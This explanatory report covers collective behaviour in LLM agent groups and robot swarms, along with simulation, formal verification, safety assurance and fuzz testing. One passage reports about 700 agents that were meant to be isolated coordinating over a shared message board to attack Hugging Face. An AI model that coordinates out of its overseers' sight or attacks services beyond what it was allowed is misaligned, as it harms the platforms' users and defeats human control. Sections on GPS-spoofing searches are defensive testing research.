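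In the experiments, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly as groups became larger, while the agents' own leanings tended to matter less. Large groups were therefore at least as likely as small ones to get stuck with an opinion that their members would not choose alone. But the experiments measured opinions, and agents may behave differently when they have to act.

### Swarm, tribe or group agent?

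A real incident in July 2026 has made the question of what to call these groups more pressing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

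Michael Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that these agents formed a tribe. He writes that swarms arise when members react to their neighbours, as ants and birds do, while tribes also have norms that members learn from one another, ideals they will make sacrifices for, and institutions that keep the group going. Morris reports that the agents invented commands for acting together, made sacrifices for the group and created identity badges to exclude impostors.

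Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the study of naming conventions, does call the group a swarm. *AI: the swarm is here* (Baronchelli, 2026) argues that the agents did not need an all-knowing commander, because the shared message board made local discoveries available to the whole group. This is a form of stigmergy, since the messages remained for others to use. Unlike a scent trail, though, a message board can carry a discovery to distant agents at once.

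A third possibility is that the group itself is an agent. *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026) discusses this idea with the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the concept of "group agency", which treats some collectives, such as companies and states, as agents with their own goals. If the group is an agent in this sense, it should look for another way to reach its goal when one way is blocked, even if its members change.

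Neither shared norms nor sacrifices prove Morris right. Agents in the naming game developed a shared convention by meeting in pairs, without knowing that a group existed, and worker ants make sacrifices too. Still, the labels lead to different predictions about what happens when someone interferes with a group.

| Interference | If the group is a swarm | If the group is a tribe |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a few compromised agents | The others follow them | The others notice and reject agents that break the norms |
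| Someone removes the most influential agents | Little changes, because there are no leaders | The group loses direction until others take their place |
| Someone erases the shared messages | Coordination stops until new traces build up | Members rebuild it from the norms they remember |

The first prediction, from Morris, is that a few compromised agents can lead a whole swarm "off a cliff". The naming game comes closest to testing this, and its results were mixed. A single committed agent sometimes swayed the whole group, while other groups held out against a majority. The same kind of group may therefore look like a swarm with one model and more like a tribe with another. The July incident cannot settle the question because nobody varied the conditions.

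In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Ben Bariach and Harry Law define unruly swarms as populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even when each agent has been separately aligned, or made to act in accordance with human values. They argue that agents that are aligned individually may not be aligned as a group, and that real environments will always include some agents that are not aligned.

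The main example is a fleet of 100 fishing boats that receives a warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, and the other ten keep fishing and return with a full catch. If a tenth of the captains who still obeyed the warnings stopped doing so after each such morning, fewer than half of the original 90 would be turning back after a week. The example supports the second part of the argument better than the first, because ten of the captains behaved badly from the start. The experiments on conformity are better evidence for the first part, because in them a whole group can settle on an opinion that its members lean against.

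Bariach and Law agree that safer agents make a safer environment more likely. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, also accepts that it still matters whether a single model behaves well, but calls this question "the wrong size" for a world where agents from many owners interact.

If Bariach and Law are right, the same agents could behave well in one environment and badly in another, depending on what each environment rewards and which other agents they meet. If aligning individual agents were enough, harmful group behaviour should become rarer as each model improves, whatever the environment. Researchers could test this by keeping the agents the same and changing the rewards or the mix of agents around them, without having to decide between "swarm" and "tribe".

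## How far can simulation and proof predict what a swarm will do?

Engineers can try to predict how a swarm will behave before they release it by simulating it or by proving something about it. A simulation shows what happens in the runs they try, but it can greatly overestimate how well the swarm will perform, especially if a program designed the swarm using the same simulator. A proof covers every possible run of a simplified model, but a direct proof soon needs more computing power than anyone has, and each way of shortening it leaves out something about the swarm.

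### How a design comes to depend on its simulator

Nobody has a general method for working out which local rules will produce a desired group behaviour. According to Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, designers of robot swarms typically borrow from animals or proceed by trial and error. An alternative is to let a program do the trial and error. It generates many controllers, simulates a swarm with each one, and builds on those that score best. (A controller here is the program that runs inside each robot, not a central one.)

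EvoStick is a simple method of this kind. Its controller is a small neural network that turns 25 inputs, mostly sensor readings, into speeds for the robot's two wheels. EvoStick starts with 100 random networks. In each round it keeps the best 20 and replaces the other 80 with randomly altered copies of those 20.

This process keeps whatever raises the score, including tricks that work only in the simulator. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) describes a likely example. The simulated robots slid past walls and one another, so collisions barely hindered them. Real robots with the same networks tended to get stuck and cluster, mostly against the walls. The simulated robots also moved in orderly circles, but some of the real ones could not, probably because real robots differ slightly in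 their sensors and motors.

The reality gap is the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on real robots. Hasselmann and colleagues measured it for EvoStick and eight more advanced ways of evolving networks. Each method produced ten controllers for each of five tasks, such as gathering on a black patch or passing through a gate in the right direction, and the researchers then tested the controllers on swarms of 20 e-pucks. All nine methods did far better than random wandering in simulation but at best slightly better on real robots, where the differences between the methods disappeared.

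The random wanderers did about equally well in simulation and in reality. This suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the evolved networks failed because evolution had fitted them too closely to it, a problem called overfitting. Stopping evolution early may help, although Hasselmann and colleagues say nobody has yet turned this into a reliable method.

Evolution can also settle on a poor solution inside the simulator if the score does not reward the intermediate steps towards a good one. Gomes and colleagues instead rewarded networks for behaving differently from earlier ones. This avoided the problem in simulations of robots that had to gather together or share a charging station, but the search could waste time on new but useless behaviour. The method does not address the reality gap, because a new behaviour can depend on the simulator as much as a high-scoring one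 can.

### Four ways to design a swarm

*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared EvoStick with three other approaches. One was Vanilla, a program that builds controllers from six ready-made behaviours, such as "explore", "stop" and "move towards the light", and six conditions for switching between them, such as "the floor is black". A controller may use at most four behaviours. In the other two approaches, human experts either programmed the robots as they liked or had to use Vanilla's behaviours and conditions.

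Five researchers with about two years' experience in swarm robotics each invented a task without knowing which parts Vanilla had. Each then had four hours to solve one colleague's task freely and four hours to solve another's with Vanilla's parts. The two programs could use 200,000 simulated runs per task. Nobody could adjust a controller after seeing it on real robots. The experimenters tested every design ten times in simulation and ten times with 20 e-pucks, in an arena of about five square metres.

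| Task | What the score rewards | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Robots on a white area with walls on three sides | Vanilla and the experts using its parts did best; EvoStick lost heavily in the move from simulation |
| Covering network | Area covered by the largest connected group | EvoStick and the experts using parts did best |
| Coverage with forbidden areas | Short distances from any point to the nearest robot outside the black areas | All four were within a few centimetres of one another |
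| Surface and perimeter | Robots spread over a white square and around a black circle | EvoStick did significantly worse than the others |
| Gathering with cues | Robots on a black area, with a light to guide them | Vanilla did slightly better than the experts and significantly better than EvoStick |

For the shelter and gathering tasks, the robots on the target area were counted every tenth of a second for two minutes, and the score was the sum of those counts, so a swarm of 20 could score at most 24,000. Francesca and colleagues combined the results of the five tasks by ranking the real runs. The experts who had to use the parts came first and Vanilla second. EvoStick and the experts who programmed freely did significantly worse than both.

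The experts' results surprised the experimenters, who had expected people to do better without restrictions. Controllers that people wrote freely also lost performance on real robots, so the reality gap affects more than evolved controllers. However, these experts could not test their work on robots and revise it, as engineers usually do, so the experiment measures how well people can design a swarm from simulation alone.

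Vanilla also searches differently from EvoStick, which might have explained its better results. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012) had tested this in *AutoMoDe* by optimising neural networks with Vanilla's search procedure. The networks did no better than EvoStick's, so the limited set of parts is the more likely explanation. With fewer possible designs, a program has fewer ways to exploit the simulator. A later version with a better search procedure, described in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015), outperformed even the experts who used the parts. However, the parts also limit the swarm, which could not perform a task that needs a seventh behaviour.

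### When the better design in simulation is worse in reality

A simulator can rank swarm designs in the wrong order because some designs lose a much larger share of their performance than others on real robots. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) found an average loss of 81 per cent for EvoStick and 29 per cent for the improved version of Vanilla. Suppose an EvoStick swarm collects 100 items in simulation and an improved Vanilla swarm collects 60. With these average losses, they would collect 19 and about 43 items in reality. Ligot and Birattari call such a reversal a rank inversion.

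To find out how often simulators mislead in this way, they collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 45 tasks, all of which had been tested on real e-pucks. They then formed 43,520 pairs of controllers, each from the same study, and checked whether the controller that did better in simulation had also done better in reality. Besides the simulator used to design the controllers, they tried others with different settings, which they call pseudo-realities.

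| Simulator used for the prediction | Typical error, as a share of the real score | Correct choices, all pairs | Correct choices, pairs from different design approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used for the design | 100% | 47% | 51% |
| A second one, chosen by hand | 51% | 54% | 67% |
| One with randomly chosen settings | 64% | 51% | 60% |

Predictions from the simulator used for the design were right slightly less often than a coin toss would be. Most controllers had only one real run, so luck probably accounts for some of the errors. But luck cannot explain why the errors depended so much on how the controller was made. The typical prediction was about six times the real score for evolved networks, but was off by about 30 per cent for controllers built from parts or written by people.

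The second simulator helped mainly by showing which design approach was more fragile. When both controllers came from the same approach, it was right only 46 per cent of the time. Averaging over many randomly chosen simulators did not solve the problem either, since the accuracy of choices stopped improving at about 30 simulators and was significantly lower with 500.

The second simulator predicted real performance better because the controllers had not been fitted to it, not because it was more realistic. Ligot and Birattari tested its realism by designing new controllers in it and running them on 20 real robots. EvoStick's controllers lost 86 per cent of their performance, and those built from parts lost 25 per cent, much the same as before. *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* reports an earlier pair of experiments in which performance dropped between two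 simulators even though the second was no more complex than the first.

Making simulators more accurate is still worthwhile, but it has limits. The 2023 review *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* notes that detailed simulations of thousands of robots would need more computing power than researchers can reasonably provide. The 2025 review *Towards applied swarm robotics* reports that Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, often has trouble simulating more than a few dozen robots. It adds that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, seems to have similar trouble with the reality gap, judging by how few convincing tests there are on real swarms. It also warns that pseudo-realities cannot guarantee that a swarm will work.

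### Checking every possible run

Even a perfect simulator would cover only the runs that someone tried. Model checking automatically searches all the states of a system model for violations of a stated property. If the property can fail, the program returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

*Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to a rule meant to keep a swarm together by radio. Julien Nembrini developed the rule, called the alpha algorithm, in a 2005 thesis. Each robot drives forward and regularly counts the robots within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns round, since a low count suggests it is leaving the swarm. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction to keep the swarm from clumping.

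A model checker needs a finite number of states, so Dixon and colleagues put the robots on a small square grid. A robot that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Each robot faces north, south, east or west, moves one square at a time, and detects robots in the eight squares around it. It is either moving normally or trying to rejoin the others. On a five-by-five grid, each robot has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 possible states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million. The largest model in the study had 2.8 billion states, with three robots on an eight-by-eight grid and extra variables for whose turn it was to move.

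The property they checked was

□◇conᵢ for every robot i

where conᵢ means that robot i has at least α neighbours, ◇ means "at some later time" and □ means "always". A robot may lose touch with the swarm, but it must always find its way back eventually. For most of the tests α was 1, so a single neighbour was enough.

The answer depended on how the model treated time:

| Who moves when | Two robots | Three robots |
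|---|---|---|
| Any robot may take many steps before another moves | Fails | Fails |
| Each robot moves once per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| Each robot moves once per round, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| All robots move at once | Holds | Fails |

The first option allows one robot to take hundreds of steps while another stands still, although it looked the most realistic because real robots share no clock. In one counterexample, two robots lost touch and then moved at such uneven rates that they never met again, one heading west forever and the other south. Real robots move at almost the same speed and check their connections several times during each movement, so two robots that lose touch react at almost the same time. Dixon and colleagues concluded that moving all the robots at once was the best approximation, and that the two-robot failures came from the model.

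The failures with three robots were real. In one, two robots travel north, one behind the other, while a third starts beside them and heads south. After one step, the third robot is two squares from the nearer of the others and has lost contact. It turns round and follows them, but all three move at the same speed, so it stays two squares behind for ever. The other two do not turn back because each still has the other as a neighbour.

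Dixon and colleagues tried to fix this by extending the radio range to two squares, but one robot still trailed the others. When they raised α to 2, so that each robot needed both others in range, all three ended up heading north. Each behaved as if it was returning to the swarm, but the swarm had broken up and none was close enough to the others to rejoin them.

A robot cannot tell from the number of its neighbours whether its group is about to split. If only one link joins part of a swarm to the rest, the swarm divides when that link breaks, even though the robots on each side may still have enough neighbours. Nembrini had already found this flaw and developed an improved rule, called beta, to overcome it. The study therefore shows that model checking can find a real fault in a swarm rule, but not that it finds faults other methods miss.

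A counterexample also does not show how often a failure will occur. Earlier experiments with the alpha algorithm typically used 40 robots and thresholds of 5, 10 or 15, and results from three robots are a poor guide to how often such a swarm would split. Dixon and colleagues reply that very small swarms are a demanding test of a rule, and that larger simulated swarms did not always stay together either. They also proved that some failures found on a small grid also occur on every larger grid, if all the robots move at once and the failure does not depend on the grid's joined edges.

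The choice of property also matters. With α at 1, a swarm of four robots could split into two pairs that drive apart for ever, and the model checker would still report that the property held, because every robot would have a neighbour.

### Ten trillion states

Each added robot multiplies the number of joint states. If each robot has 20 states, ten robots have 20¹⁰ joint states, or about 10 trillion, and eleven have about 200 trillion. On the five-by-five grid, where each robot has 200 states, ten robots would have about 10²³. Dixon and colleagues' two-robot checks each took less than two minutes, but many of their three-robot checks took more than an hour. Faster computers help little, because a machine 200 times as fast could check only one more robot on the grid in the same time.

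Researchers get round this by keeping track of less. The table compares some of their options for ten robots with 20 states each.

| What the model tracks | Size of the model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The state of every robot | 10 trillion joint states | Only what the 20 states themselves omit |
| The number of robots in each state | 20 million combinations | Which robot is which |
| Whether any robot is in each state | About 1 million combinations, for any number of robots | How many robots are in each state |
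| The average fraction of robots in each state | 20 fractions that change over time | Chance, and often the robots' positions |

The last row is a mean-field model, which takes little computation but can give misleading predictions, as the standard version did for the 50 Kilobots choosing between sites.

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a property is to hold, instead of a yes or no. Dixon and colleagues describe a study that used it on foraging robots. The model tracked how many robots were resting, searching and so on, to check properties such as the swarm's energy. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, in *Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm*, used it alongside simulation to study flying vehicles that search for a target with a method modelled on ants. The results depend on the probabilities the engineer puts in, which have to come from measurements or guesses.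 The foraging model also ignored where the robots were. That may be acceptable for checking energy use, but such a model could not have been used to find the robot trailing two squares behind the others.

Parameterised verification aims to prove a property for a swarm of any size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, developed a method that replaces swarms of every size with one abstract model, which may be much smaller, and tried it on the alpha algorithm. The simplest version records only whether any robots are in each state, as in the third row of the table. It does not distinguish one robot from five, so it cannot express a requirement such as the five working e-pucks needed to reach a beacon. It may also raise false alarms about combinations of states that cannot occur in a real swarm.

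Kouvaros and Lomuscio assume that all the robots behave identically. A robot with failed motors breaks this assumption, so a proof for "any number of robots" may not cover a swarm with even one stuck robot. To cover that case, the engineer would have to add the failure to the model as a state that every robot can enter, which makes the model larger.

A model can also be small because it covers only one robot. A later case study, RoboStar's *alpha algorithm*, checked a detailed model of a single robot following the rule. Such a check can show that the robot turns when it should, but it would miss the failures with three robots, because every robot in them turned correctly.

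### A pattern that robots can be proved to form

*Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm of Anonymous, Homogeneous, Non-Communicating, Reactive Robots* (Coppola, Guo and colleagues, 2018) proves something useful about a whole swarm without searching all its joint states. The robots have no leader or memory, exchange no messages and do not know their own positions. They cannot tell one another apart, and do not know how many robots there are or what pattern they are supposed to form. Each robot senses only which nearby positions are occupied. With eight such positions, there are 255 possible local states, not counting the one in which a robot senses no others.

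The designer starts with the finished pattern and lists the local states of the robots in it. In a line running from west to east, a robot has a neighbour only to its east, only to its west, or on both sides. A robot in one of these states stays where it is, while any other robot moves around its neighbours in search of such a state.

The proof has two parts. First, the listed states must fit together only as the desired pattern. The line meets this condition, because a connected group whose members have neighbours only to the east or west has to be a line. The states listed for another pattern might also fit together in an unwanted way, and the robots would then need better sensors.

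Second, some sequence of moves must lead from any starting arrangement to the pattern. Coppola and colleagues prove this by examining what a robot can do in each local state. The number of local states does not grow with the number of robots, so this part of the proof avoids the explosion in joint states. They also prove that the robots never collide or split up. But the local conditions are stricter than necessary, so the method may reject a pattern that the robots could form.

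These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The swarm starts as one connected group.
- All the robots are identical and share a sense of direction, such as north.
- They move on a flat surface.
- Each robot can tell whether a neighbour is moving, and moves only when its neighbours are still.

Coppola and colleagues consider the first assumption unavoidable, since two groups that cannot sense each other may never meet in unlimited space. The shared direction is not necessary, but without it the robots could form fewer patterns, because they could not tell, for example, a line running east from one running north. The fourth assumption is the hardest to guarantee on real robots, which could collide if a sensor misses a moving neighbour. The proof shows that a route to the pattern always exists, but it sets no limit on the time the robots take to find it, which may be long.

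When Coppola and colleagues simulated robots that moved freely and at different times, instead of on a grid, the robots still formed the patterns without colliding or separating. This result is encouraging, but the simulation is subject to the reality gap.

### Does emergence defeat prediction?

One view is that swarms are no harder to validate than other complex systems. Each robot runs a much simpler program than a large single robot would. Dixon and colleagues note that engineers often write such programs as a short list of states and transitions, which suits a model checker. Ordinary concurrent software also has far too many combined states to check one by one. Swarms even have an advantage, because a model checker can count how many identical robots are in each state instead of tracking each robot separately.

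Hasselmann and colleagues point out that nobody knows when designing a swarm which robots will meet or when, whereas engineers can usually decide in advance which parts of an ordinary machine affect one another. The failure with three robots depended on which robots met and when. Any two would have stayed together, but the failure began when two robots had each other as neighbours while the third drove away.

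The pattern proof establishes where the robots can settle from every connected starting position without running any of them. This contradicts the opinion, reported by Vega and Nowzari, that the only way to know what will emerge is to "press play and find out". By Goldstein's definition, a pattern that can be predicted this way would not be emergent, but that gives an engineer no reason to stop looking for proofs.

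Making a swarm predictable can limit what it does. Coppola and colleagues obtained their guarantee by restricting how the robots move, and Vega and Nowzari suggest that a system with no emergent properties would be inflexible. They suggest that engineers combine swarms whose behaviour is reproducible with some top-down guidance. Their model is a sheepdog steering a flock. The dog need not predict every sheep's path, as long as the flock reliably moves away from it.

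Proof suits questions such as whether robots can ever collide or lose one another. It is much less useful for predicting how many items 20 robots will collect, because that depends on friction, worn motors and other details that models leave out. Simulation can estimate this number, but the e-puck studies show that the estimate can be wrong by a factor of six. Assurance processes therefore usually combine both methods with trials on real robots.

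Groups of language-model agents are easier to test realistically than robot swarms. They have no physical bodies to simulate, so a test can run the same program that people will later use, although the agents may meet other companies' agents and unfamiliar tasks after release. Proving how a group will behave is much harder than it is for robots. In the ten-letter naming game, the possible memories of 24 agents combine into as many as 10²⁴⁰ joint states. A model checker would also need to know how an agent responds to each memory, and so far researchers can only find that out by running the model.

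## Which design and testing practices reduce the risk?

A swarm can fail even when every agent passes its own tests, so engineers have to look for failures of the whole group. They can work out how a fault in one agent would affect the others, set numerical limits on group behaviour, and search simulations for runs that go wrong. Automated searches have found dozens of failures in published drone algorithms, and repeat searches suggest that many of the fixes for these failures work. There is much less evidence that formal safety processes for swarms work.

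### Doing the right thing and not doing the wrong thing

In 2005, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini proposed a discipline called swarm engineering, which would design, analyse and test swarms to standards as high as those for other complex systems. They distinguished liveness, which means that a swarm does the right thing, from safety, which means that it does not do the wrong thing. The e-pucks that never got away from two stuck robots failed on liveness but hurt nobody. Drones that delivered every parcel but hit a pedestrian would fail on safety.

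Engineers have to specify both safety and liveness, because it is easy to get one by giving up the other. For example, a swarm that is never deployed is safe but never finishes its task. The two properties also require different evidence. One recorded collision proves that a swarm can be unsafe, but no recording can prove that a swarm will never finish, since it might have finished after the recording ended. A practical test of liveness therefore needs a deadline.

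To establish safety, engineers first have to list everything the swarm must not do. Winfield and Nembrini point out that no formal method exists for drawing up this list, and that engineers typically rely on "extreme brainstorming", which includes hazards that seem implausible. They also distinguish random errors, caused by faulty components, from systematic errors, which are design mistakes.

### Tracing one fault through the group

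Failure mode and effect analysis is a standard procedure for random errors. Applied to a swarm, it has five steps:

1. List the things the swarm has to do.
2. List the faults that a single agent can have, including partial failures.
3. For each fault and each task, work out how the healthy agents would respond.
4. Grade the effect on the group as none, minor or serious.
5. Change the design to prevent or weaken the serious effects.

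Winfield and Nembrini's analysis of robots that keep together by radio and surround a beacon gave these grades:

| Fault in one robot or a few | Keeping together | Staying in radio contact | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles | Surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | None | None | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Radio | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Collision sensors | None | None | None | Minor | Minor |
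| Beacon sensor | None | None | None | None | None |
| Control program | Minor | Minor | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Everything | None | None | None | None | None |

A robot whose radio fails wanders off, and the others treat it as a moving obstacle. Losing one beacon sensor hardly matters because many other robots can still sense the beacon. Winfield and Nembrini found failures of the control program very hard to predict, so they assumed the worst case, in which the robot stands still or spins but stays in contact.

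The analysis identified the danger of anchoring before the e-puck trials measured it, which is good evidence that the procedure can find important failures with little effort. But the grades assume that only a few robots are faulty, conservatively under 5 per cent. The table would also be the same for ten robots as for a hundred, although anchoring gets worse as a swarm grows. And because the procedure starts from a fault, it would not reveal the flaw in the alpha algorithm, where three healthy robots can drive apart for ever.

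### A cloakroom run by robots

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, set out a process for assuring the safety of a whole swarm. They adapted it from existing guidance on machine learning, because standards for robots mostly cover individual machines. Their example is a swarm that collects, stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The process has six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers describe the swarm and its surroundings, and list hazards at group level, such as robots blocking an important route through the cloakroom.
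2. Safety requirements: they turn the hazards into measurable limits for normal operation, operation with faults, and the worst acceptable case.
3. Data: they decide what each robot can know and what the tests must cover. Cloakroom robots exchange data only within 5 metres, and the simulations have to include robots that lose all communication.
4. Behaviour: they design the rules for a single robot, by any method, and test whether the resulting swarm does its job.
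5. Verification: they check the swarm against each safety requirement. Simulation or physical trials suit motor faults, because the movement of a robot with a faulty wheel is hard to model formally. Probabilistic model checking suits limits on how long robots stand still.
6. Deployment: they record the differences they expect between the tests and real use, then try the robots in a controlled storage area where they can shut down the entire swarm.

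At each stage, the engineers also write down how the evidence supports their safety claims, and they return to earlier stages when they find a problem. The example requirements include these:

| Type | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Performance | Fewer than one collision a day at over 0.5 metres a second when nothing is faulty |
| Adaptability | Fewer than 10% of robots stationary outside the delivery site at any time |
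| Adaptability | Every robot outside the delivery site moves at least every 100 seconds |
| Adaptability | Less than a 10% rise in stationary robots when half the swarm has motor faults affecting half its wheels |
| Environment | The swarm works as required with up to four boxes and robots per square metre |
| Human safety | Robots travel at less than 0.25 metres a second within 3 metres of a guest |
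| Human safety | A trained worker monitors between 5 and 20 robots |

Numerical limits leave less room for argument. A robot counts as stationary after more than 10 seconds without moving. A swarm of 30 is allowed two stationary robots outside the delivery site, and a swarm of 10 is allowed none.

Stating requirements as numbers also makes it easier to see what they miss. In one e-puck trial, a healthy robot kept circling a stuck one and never rejoined the swarm. The healthy robot was always moving, so it would have satisfied both rules about standing still. An engineer would also need a liveness requirement, such as a minimum number of jackets delivered per hour.

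Abeywickrama and colleagues had an expert in safety-critical systems review the requirements, and they tested all but one in the Gazebo simulator. The exception was a rule that people must carry devices that report their location to the robots. The simulated room copied a laboratory measuring 4 metres by 4 metres. In a room that small, no robot can be more than 2.8 metres from a guest standing in the middle, so the speed limit near guests would apply everywhere. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about a hall with thousands of guests. The team leaves a worked example of the entire process to future work.

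### Ten questions before launch

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, propose ten questions that engineers should be able to answer before a swarm leaves the laboratory:

1. Is this use of a swarm ethical?
2. Is it legal?
3. Can engineers analyse failures afterwards?
4. Can users step in to prevent unwanted behaviour?
5. Could a single robot physically harm people, animals or the environment?
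6. Could the swarm as a whole do so?
7. Could the behaviour of a single robot make operation unsafe?
8. Could a failure of the group's behaviour do so?
9. Could someone hack a single robot?
10. Could someone subvert the behaviour of the group?

Questions 5 to 10 come in pairs, one about a single robot and one about the group, because an answer for one robot may not hold for the group. Hunt and Hauert illustrate this with 100 imaginary "bubblebots", small floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour. One bubblebot is too small to damage a boat, but a hundred in the same place might. One with a faulty sensor might worry people on the quay, while a failure of the whole group could leave pollution undetected.

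Some of the proposed safeguards fit the evidence from real robots. For example, a bubblebot switches off if it loses power or if a sensor or motor breaks, so it could not attract its neighbours as the stuck e-pucks did. An operator can also stop the swarm by radio, after which all the robots gather in one part of the harbour for collection. This safeguard may conflict with question 6, which includes dense gatherings among its hazards. Hunt and Hauert describe the checklist as preliminary and their use of it as theoretical.

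### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults in a test to see how the whole system responds. The e-puck trials used this method, and their results show why the choice of fault matters. If the experimenters had only switched robots off, they would have concluded that the swarm coped well.

Tests also need to vary swarm size and density separately, so that engineers can tell which one caused a failure. For example, testing 10 robots in 4 square metres and then 40 in 16 changes the swarm's size while keeping its density the same.

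Each combination of swarm size, density and fault needs many test runs. If a swarm jams in 5 per cent of runs, a tester who does 20 runs has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no jams, and needs 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Three sizes, three densities and four kinds of fault make 36 combinations, which at 60 runs each come to 2,160 runs. At two minutes a run, that is three days of continuous testing, which is easy in simulation but very difficult with real robots.

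### Letting a program look for crashes

Engineers can also use a program to search for conditions that make a swarm fail. This is a form of fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs and watching for errors. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues applied it to four published drone algorithms, with between 4 and 15 drones each. Their program adds an outside drone that disturbs the swarm without crashing into it. They count a mission as failed if a swarm drone crashes or the mission takes more than about twice its usual time.

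The program also reruns each mission with small changes to work out how much the outside drone influenced each member of the swarm. If a test produces a new pattern of influence, the program tries similar tests next; otherwise, it tries something quite different. With this guidance, it found about 26 per cent more failures than a random search of the same length.

In 24 hours per algorithm, the program found 4,684 failed runs, which came down to 42 distinct failures:

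| Kind of failure | Distinct failures | An example of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two swarm drones collide | 15 | The leader has no rule for avoiding its followers, because the developers assumed it would always be in front |
| A drone hits something else | 13 | A drone far from the swarm is pulled back so strongly that it ignores a wall |
| The swarm stops making progress | 3 | The swarm waits for ever for a crashed drone to finish its task |
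| The swarm is far too slow | 11 | The swarm waits too long before giving up on a task that a drone cannot finish |

Many of these flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, and only some are emergent in the strict sense. The developers confirmed all 42 flaws and 34 of the fixes. Jung and colleagues also reproduced the leader's mistake with real drones, where it pushed a follower into a wall.

Jung and colleagues then repeated the search on the repaired algorithms. Each fix removed the flaw it targeted, but some had side effects. Limiting the pull towards the swarm kept drones from flying into walls but often left the swarm stuck, which required another fix. Two other fixes to the same algorithm conflicted until the team adjusted their settings. With all the fixes in place, the four algorithms had 2 to 11 per cent more overhead.

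Repeating a search with the same program can only show that the flaws it is able to find are gone. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, for example, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) searched for simulated missions in which a false satellite position for one drone makes other drones fail. Their first program, SwarmFuzzGraph, found no such failures for a flocking algorithm by Olfati-Saber, but an improved program, SwarmFuzzBinary, found them in most missions.

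In one mission, a drone is about to pass an obstacle on its right when a neighbour receives a false position signal and drifts away. The drone turns to follow its neighbour and hits the obstacle, while the neighbour is unharmed. SwarmFuzzBinary finds such cases by running the mission first with no false signal and then with one lasting the whole flight. If the drone passes the obstacle on opposite sides in the two runs, a signal of some length in between should send it straight into the obstacle. The program finds that length by repeatedly halving the range.

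The table shows the percentage of missions in which the program found a way to cause a failure, out of 100 for each combination.

| Algorithm | Error in position | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 metres | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| Vicsek | 10 metres | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 metres | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 metres | 75 | 99 | 100 |

Yao and colleagues attribute the rise with swarm size to their larger swarms being denser. Larger swarms also give an attacker more ways to choose one drone to mislead and another to harm. There are 20 ways with five drones and 210 with 15. Errors of 5 to 10 metres are hard to distinguish from ordinary satellite positioning errors, so a badly timed natural error might have the same effect as an attack.

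Drones can crash whether their algorithm gives priority to keeping formation or to avoiding collisions. The Vicsek algorithm puts formation first, so its drones hit obstacles. The Olfati-Saber algorithm puts avoidance first, but its drones may stop in front of an obstacle, where others run into them.

Searches of this kind are becoming more common. In *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) noted a shortage of research on testing swarms and proposed new methods. *RSFuzz* (2024) guides its search by measuring how closely the swarm follows its expected behaviour. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* reports five design flaws in two collision-avoidance algorithms, with tests in simulation and on small real drones.

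### Testing whole populations of language-model agents

Fault injection also works well for groups of language-model agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs covering 100 tasks. About a fifth of the failures for which they had complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message was missing, the share was 76 per cent, because the shortened message still read normally and the next agent accepted it.

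The layout of the group mattered much more than the model. When communication was faulty, groups with a flat layout succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for those arranged in a chain or a hierarchy. Most of the advantage came from cases where the evidence could still reach the deciding agent by another path. When Zhou and colleagues reran failed cases, 19 to 27 per cent succeeded with a flat layout, but less than 5 per cent did with a different model. These were small teams with fixed roles, so the results are better evidence about partial failure than about swarms.

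Testing a population at several sizes is even more important, because results from one agent or a pair can be wrong for a larger group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models in a naming game with two words. For one pair of words, groups running GPT-4o agreed on the same word in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size shown, and in 72, 98 and then 100 per cent as the group grew. For another pair, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more preferred the other.

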